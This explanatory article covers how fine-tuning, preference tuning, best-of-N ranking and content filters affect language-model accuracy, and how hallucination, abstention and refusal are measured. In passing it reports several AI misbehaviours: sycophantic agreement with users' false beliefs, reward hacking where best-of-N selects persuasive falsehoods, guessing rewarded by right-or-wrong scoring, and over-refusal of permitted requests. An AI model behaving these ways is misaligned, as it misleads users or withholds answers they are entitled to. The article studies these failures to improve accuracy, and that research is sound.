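# How developers' choices in fine-tuning, ranking and filtering affect the accuracy of language models

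## From a trained model to a published answer, and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and many people now ask them factual questions they once took to an encyclopedia or a search engine. How often the answers are true depends partly on the model's size and the text it learned from. It also depends on choices made by the developer, the company or group that trains, tunes and publishes the model. The developer picks the material for further training, sets the rule for choosing among candidate answers and decides which answers to withhold. Changing any of these choices can alter how many users get a true answer, a false one or none, and improving one of these numbers often makes another worse.

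### The stages behind one answer

To train Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, Reflection AI generated questions such as what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his own studio in Greenwich Village (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The answer is 1948. This is a good test case because the fact is real, checkable and obscure.

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next word of text. Beam's training text contained 23.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). None of that text is labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns a fact only as a pattern in wording. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows rules, but no rule determines the date a studio opened. If the training text didn't contain that date in a form the model can later reproduce,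 the model can only guess from what such dates usually look like.

Before this training starts, the developer decides which text to leave out. This is the earliest use of a content filter, which is any rule or classifier that removes training data, blocks a request, or withholds or replaces an answer. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text. Removing pages full of false claims could make the model's answers more accurate. But an overly broad personal-data filter might also delete the dates from a photographer's biography, and the model would then have to guess a date, such as 1948, or leave it out.

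A base model given the Leonard question might continue with a year or with a second question, since both occur in ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer by having it imitate example answers. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise −log p(y | x), summed over all the examples, where x is a question and y is the example answer to it. The developer chooses the examples. If every one contains a definite answer, the model learns to give definite answers, including to questions it has no basis for answering, an objection that *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes to ordinary SFT. Developers can address this by including examples of abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it is unsure. Reflection AI built a small set for this purpose, two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers, which made up just under 1% of the examples in the mixture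 that taught Beam its conversational behaviour. The company also deleted examples in which the model guessed at something that only live data could settle.

The next step is preference tuning, which trains the model further toward answers rated higher by people or by a reward model, a model of people's judgments that gives each answer a score. Developers also choose what the score rewards. Reflection AI asked its annotators to rate answers on nine attributes, including correctness, tone, clarity, focus and coverage. A well-organised paragraph with the wrong year can therefore score higher than a clumsy one with the right year, particularly if the annotator does not look the year up. Coverage counted more than focus in judgments of early versions of Beam, where it was the most important attribute, but the gap between them later narrowed. If raters like to have their own opinions confirmed,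 preference tuning can also produce sycophancy, which is agreement with a false belief that the user has stated.

A developer can also write down its standards and train a model to follow them. Anthropic does this for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to create artificial training data and to rank responses.

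Preference tuning is usually done with reinforcement learning, which is also used for many other kinds of training. The model writes several answers to one question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader can be a reward model or a simple comparison with an answer key. If the correct answer is 1948 and only that answer earns a point, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so the model has no reason to abstain. Giving credit for abstaining or penalizing errors changes that incentive. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach refusal, which is a decision not to answer because the content is disallowed. In Beam's safety training, Reflection AI rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, with five harmful requests for each harmless one. Harmless requests are needed to counter over-refusal,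 in which a model turns down a request that its developer's own policy would allow.

After training, a developer may have the model draft several answers and publish one. Best-of-N selection returns whichever of N drafts the reward model scores highest. A majority vote returns the most frequent answer. If eight drafts on Leonard's studio give 1948 five times, 1949 twice and "I don't know" once, the vote returns 1948. Best-of-N might also return 1948, or it might return a fluently written draft that gives 1949. Neither method can return a year that isn't in at least one draft.

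The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can change without retraining the model. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, cites a line on formatting from the prompt of Claude Opus 4.5. It says that such prompts can change rapidly, and that Anthropic publishes its prompts while other laboratories keep theirs private. For the Leonard question, an instruction about confidence would matter more than one about formatting. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, puts such an instruction before every question, telling the model to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) applies a chain of command, under which the model obeys users and the businesses that build on it, except in categories that call for a refusal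 or a safe completion (a limited answer without the dangerous part).

Filters are used again at the last stage. A classifier can block the question before it reaches the model, or withhold or replace the finished answer. A rule against locating private individuals could unintentionally block a question about a photographer's career if it ties a named man to a named neighbourhood. A filter that recognised false answers would stop the wrong answer, 1949, from reaching the user. An outside observer may find it hard to tell a filtered answer from a refusal by the model. In one of its biology tests, Reflection AI counts both as refusals, along with empty replies.

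### Four failures that look alike

A user who does not get "1948" rarely learns why. The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the fact. It may then invent a year. A plausible false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination. More data or a larger model could help here, but changing the tone or the filters could not.

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has stored the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has stored a fact separately from whether it can recall it. The researchers took facts from Wikipedia and gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model completed the passage correctly, or answered a question placed at the end of it, in more than half of its gradable attempts. To count as knowing the fact, the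 model also had to answer four ordinary questions without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction (for example, from the club to the band that first played there, as well as from the band to the club). The strongest models tested had encoded 95–98% of the facts but still failed on 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The share encoded would probably be lower for more obscure material, since developers are likely to train on Wikipedia. Even so, one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that many seemingly missing facts are among the model's improbable answers, so they don't appear in its single most likely reply, and that reinforcement learning can make them more probable without adding new knowledge.

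A model can also give a false answer because its training text contained the error, or contained a truth that loses its meaning out of context. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) lists this source alongside failed retrieval and fabrication. It defines hallucination more narrowly than usual, as only false or misleading output from a model that has access to the correct fact.

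Abstention is easier to recognise, because the reply admits uncertainty. "I don't know" is the best available reply if the date is missing from the model, but it counts as a failure if the model would otherwise have answered 1948. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) observes that such failures are difficult to count, because doing so requires knowing which facts the model has learned. Training can also change when a model abstains without changing the facts it has stored. Reflection AI says its abstention training taught Beam no new facts and led to fewer wrong answers, not more right ones.

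When a model refuses to answer, it may know the fact, but the developer has made the answer unavailable. A refusal can be what the policy intends, or it can be a mistake, when a sensitive word in a harmless question triggers the safety training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the result as a loss of truthfulness "by omission". Refusals worded as ignorance ("I have no information on that") are the hardest for users to recognize because they read like honest abstentions.

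None of this covers a reply that misleads even though every sentence in it is true. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, measures misleadingness by the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true. A reply can mislead by leaving out a key fact. For example, a loan summary that lists the low monthly payment but omits the penalty for early repayment contains no error that a fact-checker could mark. Order and wording can also mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models a fixed list of facts for and against a decision and changed only the system message, from a neutral one to one with an institutional goal such as raising enrolment. The models seldom dropped facts, but they moved the favourable ones forward and softened the unfavourable ones, for instance by calling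 a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". A test that compares short answers with an answer key would not detect these changes.

### What "accurate" can mean

If a model answers c of n questions correctly, i incorrectly and a not at all, then n = c + i + a. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, c/n, with unanswered questions counted as not correct. The error rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly, i/n. Precision when answering is the share of the model's answers that are correct, c/(c + i). The truthfulness score, 100·(c − i)/n, subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and counts unanswered questions as zero, on a scale from −100 to +100.

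Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 35 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 55. OpenAI published similar results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

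| Measure | Model A | Model B | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 60% | 10% | 75% | 26% |
| Precision when answering | 40% | 78% | 24% | 46% |
| Truthfulness score | −20 | +25 | −51 | −4 |

Model A scores better on accuracy and worse on every other measure. If a developer replaced A with B, users would get five fewer correct answers per hundred questions, but also fifty fewer false ones. A critic could cite the first figure and the developer the second, and both would be right, so whether the change hurt accuracy depends on which measure is used.

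Which model has the higher truthfulness score depends on the weights chosen. Wei and colleagues make the weights adjustable and use +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a false one by default. If a false answer loses w points instead, A scores 40 − 60w and B scores 35 − 10w, so A comes out ahead only when w is below 0.1. A weight that low may be fair for a pub quiz but would be absurd for questions about the dose of a medicine. A model that abstains from everything gets zero. Jackson and colleagues, whose index uses the same subtraction, note that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. Some researchers prefer a measure that penalizes constant abstention. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, 2c/(2c + 2i + a), which is 40% for Model A and 48% for Model B.

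Published figures need careful reading because papers use the same name for different measures. In *TruthRL*, "hallucination rate" is the error rate defined above, 60% for Model A and 10% for Model B. Jackson and colleagues use the term for the share of false answers among all questions that the model failed to answer correctly, which gives 100% for A and 15% for B. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as accurate, so Model B could reach an "accuracy" of 90%. Marking errors can also distort the figures. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a reply that doesn't match the answer key may be a valid answer that the key omits. The value *a* also includes abstentions, refusals and blocked replies unless the tester separates them.

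Calibration is a different measure, of how closely stated or implied confidence matches the actual hit rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. If Model A attached "90% sure" to each of its answers, it would be overconfident by 50 percentage points. If it attached "40% sure" instead, it would be well calibrated. 60 of its 100 answers would still be wrong, but users would at least know to check them.

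Evidence on the effects of developers' choices comes in several kinds. Mathematical results hold for every model that meets their assumptions, but they cannot show how closely a real product meets them. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time and can establish a cause, though only for the models and questions tested. Tests of censored models can show whether a fact is missing or suppressed. Audits record how systems in use replied on a given date, but auditors usually cannot see why. When developers document a product change, they give their reason for it, often without a comparison that would confirm it.

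## What mathematics predicts about guessing, ranking and blocking

A base model will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower limit on how often this happens. They also show why common ways of scoring models reward guessing over answering "I don't know". The paper, published in *Nature*, develops the argument of their 2025 preprint.

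### Why a base model invents facts

The proof turns writing into a sorting task. Picture a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the source of the training text and half drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each one "valid" or "error". A language model can do this without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues set a cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and label a statement valid if its probability is higher than that. Let m be the share of the pile that this rule labels wrongly, and let err be the probability that the model produces a falsehood when it writes freely. Then

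err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures poor calibration. If the last two terms are small, the model writes falsehoods at least about twice as often as it mislabels statements.

The factor of two comes from the falsehoods above the cut-off. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to the labelling error, since falsehoods make up half the pile, but the model writes each with a probability above 1/|E|. Below the cut-off, the labelling mistakes are true statements labelled as errors. A calibrated model writes about as much text below the cut-off as the training source contains there. At most |V| true statements fall below the cut-off, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less, so they make up only a little of that text and the rest must be false.

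The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has far more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so this version of the bound is useless for such questions.

The other correction, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training source that lie above the cut-off. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever the two shares differ, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by some constant would lower the training loss.

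Suppose that the training text never gives one person's birthday, and that people in such text always reply with a date when asked for a birthday. A calibrated base model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and m is 1/2. The bound then implies an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. The bound doesn't rule this out because such a model is very poorly calibrated. It only gives a reply that the training source never uses, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side is negative.

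This exception matters in a dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recounts proofs, based on the halting problem and related arguments, that no computable model can verify every truth. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that answers from a question-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their theorem therefore applies only to base models. Later training can break the calibration it depends on, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

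Most obscure facts are not entirely absent from the world's text. The year in which Herman Leonard opened his studio might appear in a single obituary. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate sr, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

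where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The bound would hold even for a model that perfectly memorised every fact it had read only once, so it does not depend on forgetting. Single mentions matter because their share of a sample is close to the probability that the next item will be entirely new, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the bound by choosing the right answers to unseen questions only after training has ended. This makes no difference to the model, which has no information about those answers and can label them no better than by chance. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises everything it has seen, guesses at the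 rest and errs at a rate of at most about sr, so the bound cannot be raised by much.

The sampling term becomes negligible only with a lot of data. It is about 0.90 for ten thousand examples, 0.12 for a million and 0.005 for a billion. With a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is therefore zero with ten thousand examples, 8% with a million and 19% with a billion, before any deduction for δ.

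In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each word from the one before it. They trained the models on records of real films and varied how often each record appeared. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the slope expected from a perfectly calibrated model. The bound allows this because calibration worsened at the same time. The exact slope varied with the model and the data, so the singleton rate is a poor predictor of a particular product's error rate. But the results do seem to offer developers a way to reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy.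 The effect was significant in six of eight configurations. This counts against the common practice of removing every duplicate from training text.

The second bound also assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely to be correct and that no fact gives a clue to another. Real facts rarely meet these conditions. For example, the photographer's birth date rules out any earlier opening date for his studio, and the names of his early clients narrow the range further. *Innovation* (2026) finds that one version of the 2024 theorem on which this bound is based gives no useful bound once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala had removed that dependence only by adding an assumption about how probability is distributed over the facts.

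Missing facts are only one source of error. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence with "He", whether the right ending is "her mind" or "his mind". It therefore errs at least half the time on an even mix of the two, and fixing this would take a better model rather than more text.

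### When a guess pays

After pretraining, a developer can teach a model to abstain, but right-or-wrong marking gives it no credit for doing so. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, guessing has an expected score of p points and abstaining scores zero, so any guess that might be correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses at 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will be right about 3 times and wrong about 997 times, and it will rank above a model that abstains on all of them. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail, and a wrong guess after a failed search still loses no points.

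Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, which would include an abstention, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, so a guess pays only if

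p > t = L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed to answer (t) | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.80 |
| 1 | above 50% | +0.60 |
| 3 | above 75% | +0.20 |
| 9 | above 90% | −1.00 |

(The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this is a misprint because its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.) A tester can create the same incentive without penalties by awarding t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error.

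School examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the marking scheme, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a model that rarely guesses will do better under some schemes and one that often guesses will do better under others. Stating the penalty lets a single model adjust when it guesses, so it can be the best under all of them.

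A new run tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, first without a stated scoring scheme and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme stated: correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| No scheme stated: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No scheme stated: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess: correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
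| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Told to guess: no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Without a stated scheme, o4-mini again has the higher accuracy, but when both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini scored lower before because it abstained on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Telling it to guess changed its response from an abstention to an answer on about 62% of all questions. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of these new answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could choose which questions to answer.

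This comparison is good evidence that accuracy alone can rank two models in the wrong order, but weaker evidence that leaderboards cause developers to train models that guess. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, which made both models, but the comparison doesn't show how the company chose between training methods. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related objection that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of hallucination but do not separate the two empirically. The 2026 paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because the model knows almost equally little in both cases but the honest reply differs.

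### Whether models can follow the threshold

The formula t = L/(1 + L) describes a test-taker who knows p and acts on it. Language models do this imperfectly at best. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty stated in the prompt and found that the models' stated confidence hardly changed. That is appropriate, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. But the models also kept answering when the penalty for an error far exceeded the possible gain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind".

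In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more often each time the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. Making a model abstain when two of its answers disagreed raised scores under every stated penalty, but lowered ordinary accuracy when no scoring scheme was stated.

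The wording of the scheme also matters. In theory, a penalty of 3 for errors and a reward of 0.75 for abstaining create the same incentive, but in one experiment that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews, models responded far more to the reward than to the penalty. In another, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A developer who raises L in the prompt therefore cannot assume that the model will move to the matching threshold.

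*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, 1,000 questions with the option to abstain and no stated threshold. The model's confidence predicted when it would abstain, with a threshold near 39%. By the formula, that threshold would be optimal if each error lost about 0.63 points. This model's confidence is therefore a usable measure of its uncertainty, and the model applies a threshold without being given one, but that threshold is far too low for medical questions.

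Even a model that obeyed the rule exactly might have to give up many correct answers. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. It answers every question at a penalty of 1 and none at a penalty of 9. Real models fall somewhere between this one and a model whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. In a simulation based on a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that reducing errors to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers.

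*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that abstention can hide a model's errors about the world without correcting them. This is true, but it doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, who aimed to reduce false answers, not ignorance. They do acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, and that marking answers only as correct, wrong or absent ignores hedged replies and the difference between minor and dangerous errors.

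### Why more candidates can give a worse answer

A developer who wants more correct answers, and not only fewer false ones, may have the model draft several answers to a question and pick the best. In this method, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines formally as best-of-N, the system draws N answers y₁, …, y_N to a question x independently from the model's distribution π(y | x). It returns the one with the highest reward-model score, r̂(x, y). The developer wants to maximise the true quality, r*(x, y), but can observe only r̂.

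Suppose each draft is correct with probability 0.50, plainly wrong with probability 0.49 and a persuasive falsehood with probability 0.01. The reward model ranks persuasive falsehoods first, correct answers second and plainly wrong ones last. It would score very well on an ordinary test, ranking the correct draft higher 98% of the time when given one correct and one incorrect draft at random. Best-of-N returns a correct draft if none of the N drafts is a persuasive falsehood and at least one is correct. The chance that none is a persuasive falsehood is 0.99^N, and the chance that all are plainly wrong is 0.49^N, so the chance of returning a correct draft is 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

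| Drafts (N) | Correct answer | Plainly wrong answer | Persuasive falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 6 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 16 | 85% | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | under 0.1% | 92% |

The first few drafts help because they give the reward model alternatives to plain mistakes. After six, the selected draft is rarely a plain mistake, and every extra draft is another chance for a persuasive falsehood to appear and be selected. A better reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If persuasive falsehoods made up only 0.1% of drafts, the success rate would still be 77% at N = 256, but it would fall to 37% at N = 1,000.

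Huang and colleagues show that this pattern is general. They measure the reward model's error, ε², as the average squared difference between r̂ and r* over answers drawn from the model. If true quality in the example is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, and the scores are 1 for persuasive falsehoods, 0.9 for correct answers and 0 for plain mistakes, then ε² is only 0.015. Persuasive falsehoods are too rare among the drawn answers to affect the average much, but they become common among the selected answers.

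The second quantity is coverage, C, which measures how much probability the model already gives to good answers. It is the average of π*(y | x)/π(y | x) over answers drawn from π*, the ideal distribution the developer wants the model to match. If π* always returns one particular good answer and the model produces it with probability q, then C = 1/q. C is 2 if that answer appears in half the drafts and 100 if it appears in 1% of them.

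Every selection method has cases where the quality of the chosen answer falls short of the ideal by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), provided that C is at least 16. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing more drafts cannot remove it, so the developer has to improve either the reward model or the model that writes the drafts.

Best-of-N can do worse than this minimum. Leaving out constants, its shortfall is at most

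R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

where R is the highest possible quality score. The first term shrinks as N grows, since a larger pool is more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows, since a larger pool also contains more answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth is real in some cases and not a weakness of their proof, and they also measured a rise and fall on school mathematics problems. With the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the ideal method achieves ε. For ε = 0.001 that is 0.01 against 0.001, ignoring the other factors. The gap largely closes if the model gives a reasonable probability to every answer that the ideal distribution favours.

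They propose an alternative that samples from the drafts instead of always taking the top one. An answer's chance of selection rises with its score, but a cap limits how far selection can multiply the answer's original probability. A setting, β, controls how tight the cap is. With the scores above and β = 0.2, the method's target distribution gives a correct answer 97.5% of the time and a persuasive falsehood 2.5% of the time, however many drafts the developer generates. If β is too small, the cap has little effect and persuasive falsehoods become common again.

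Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point at which true quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. Beyond it the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. They replace each score with its percentile u among the model's possible answers, which lets them treat true quality as a function r(u). The best N then satisfies

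∫ r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the example, r(u) is 1 between the 49th and 99th percentiles and 0 elsewhere. The solution is N = 6.06, which matches the table.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four scenarios. Quality improves with every extra draft if the reward model ranks answers correctly, and declines from the start if it ranks them in reverse. The example above is the third scenario, reward hacking, in which quality rises and then falls. In the fourth, which they call reward grokking, quality falls and then rises. Suppose a reward model scores short correct answers (50% of drafts) lowest, fluent errors (49%) higher, and correct answers with a full explanation (1%) highest. The chance of returning a correct answer falls from 51% with one draft to 7% with six, then climbs to 92% with 256. A developer who stopped testing at N = 6 would wrongly conclude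 that best-of-N does not help.

Their theorem states that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. For best-of-N, it holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the first example also included a tiny group of outstanding correct answers, 0.01% of drafts, that the reward model ranks even above the persuasive falsehoods. The success rate would then peak at 93% with six drafts, fall to about 5% near N = 460 and rise again. Finding one peak in a test therefore does not rule out another at a larger N.

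Finding the threshold also requires true scores for a sample of answers, which a developer might get from experts or from a much more expensive reward model. The developer then has to use one value of N for every question, although the best value varies by question. These difficulties disappear when a program can check the answer exactly, as with many calculations and formal proofs, because ε is then zero and extra drafts can only help.

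### What a filter blocks

A filter checks answers one at a time, so it has no equivalent of a large N. Its results depend heavily on how common disallowed answers are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are disallowed, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 3% of the rest. It blocks 190 disallowed answers and misses 10. It also blocks 294 of the 9,800 allowed answers, so 61% of the 484 answers it blocks are allowed ones.

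| Disallowed answers per 10,000 | Disallowed answers blocked | Allowed answers blocked | Share of blocked answers that were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 240 | 11% |
| 200 | 190 | 294 | 61% |
| 20 | 19 | 299 | 94% |

The filter is equally good in all three rows. A developer who tests it on a collection where one answer in five is disallowed will get the result in the first row, while users of a general-purpose assistant may get the result in the last. To bring the share in the middle row down to 10%, the developer would have to cut wrongful blocks from 3% of allowed answers to about 0.2%.

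Blocking an answer cannot raise accuracy unless the system replaces it with a better one, but it can lower the error rate. Precision when answering rises only if the blocked answers are less often correct than the ones that get through. If 80% of allowed answers are correct and the filter blocks some of them without regard to truth, the 294 wrongful blocks remove about 235 correct answers and 59 false ones, and precision among the allowed answers stays at 80%.

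The threshold for guessing also determines whether such a loss is worth accepting. Withholding a group of answers improves the total score if the share of correct ones is below L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point per error, withholding those 294 answers lowers the score by 176 points. With a penalty of 9, it raises the score by 294 points, even though most of the answers were correct. A model that could identify its own doubtful answers would still do better than a filter that blocks at random, because it could avoid the same errors while withholding fewer correct answers. The score also counts an accurate recipe for a poison as a correct answer, because it leaves out the harm that a disallowed answer might do, which is the usual reason for having the filter.

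The calculation treats 95% and 3% as fixed, but both rates vary in practice. People who want disallowed material rephrase their requests until one gets through, so the filter catches less than it did in testing. Developers also use more than one filter. If a second filter with the same rates made its mistakes independently of the first, the two would catch nearly all 200 disallowed answers but block 579 allowed ones, or 74% of everything withheld.

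Wrongful blocks also tend to cluster around sensitive words. If half of the 294 fell on one topic that accounted for 500 of the allowed answers, people asking about that topic would lose 29% of their answers, while everyone else would lose less than 2%.

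## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

An annotator who writes example answers for supervised fine-tuning can look up the year Herman Leonard opened his studio, but a model that never learned the year is still trained to imitate the answer. Such an example encourages the model to guess and may also make it forget other dates it could recall before. Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that these examples cause hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

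### Sorting facts by what the model can recall

Gekhman and colleagues needed to determine which facts their base model, Google's PaLM 2-M, already knew. They took questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model each one using ten different prompts, each of which began with four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, which gave 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

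| Group | Most likely answer | Random draws | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

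The model may have encoded some of the Unknown facts without being able to recall them, even though it answered each question wrongly 170 times. But the label was reliable in practice, since the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning, whatever training data the team used.

The training sets were all the same size, and the share of Unknown facts in them ranged from 0 to 100%. No subject or answer appeared in both the training set and the test, so the model had to answer the test using what it had learned before fine-tuning. A lower score therefore meant that the model was giving wrong answers about facts it could have recalled.

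The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Stopping training at that point (early stopping) made the Unknown examples almost harmless, and deleting them from the training set hardly changed the result. After 50 epochs, the model had memorised the whole training set, and the Unknown examples had clearly lowered its test accuracy. A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 95.6% on HighlyKnown test questions at its peak and 55.8% at the end.

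A straight line describes the relationship well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u,

in percentage points, where k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for Unknown examples. The fit explains 86% of the variation. By this formula, learning an Unknown half of the training set costs about 4 points, which is also what a model trained on such a set lost between its peak (43.0%) and the end (38.8%). The damage spread to seven kinds of question that the training never touched, though there the loss was at most 6 points instead of 14. Training on where places are, for example, could hurt answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without grounds.

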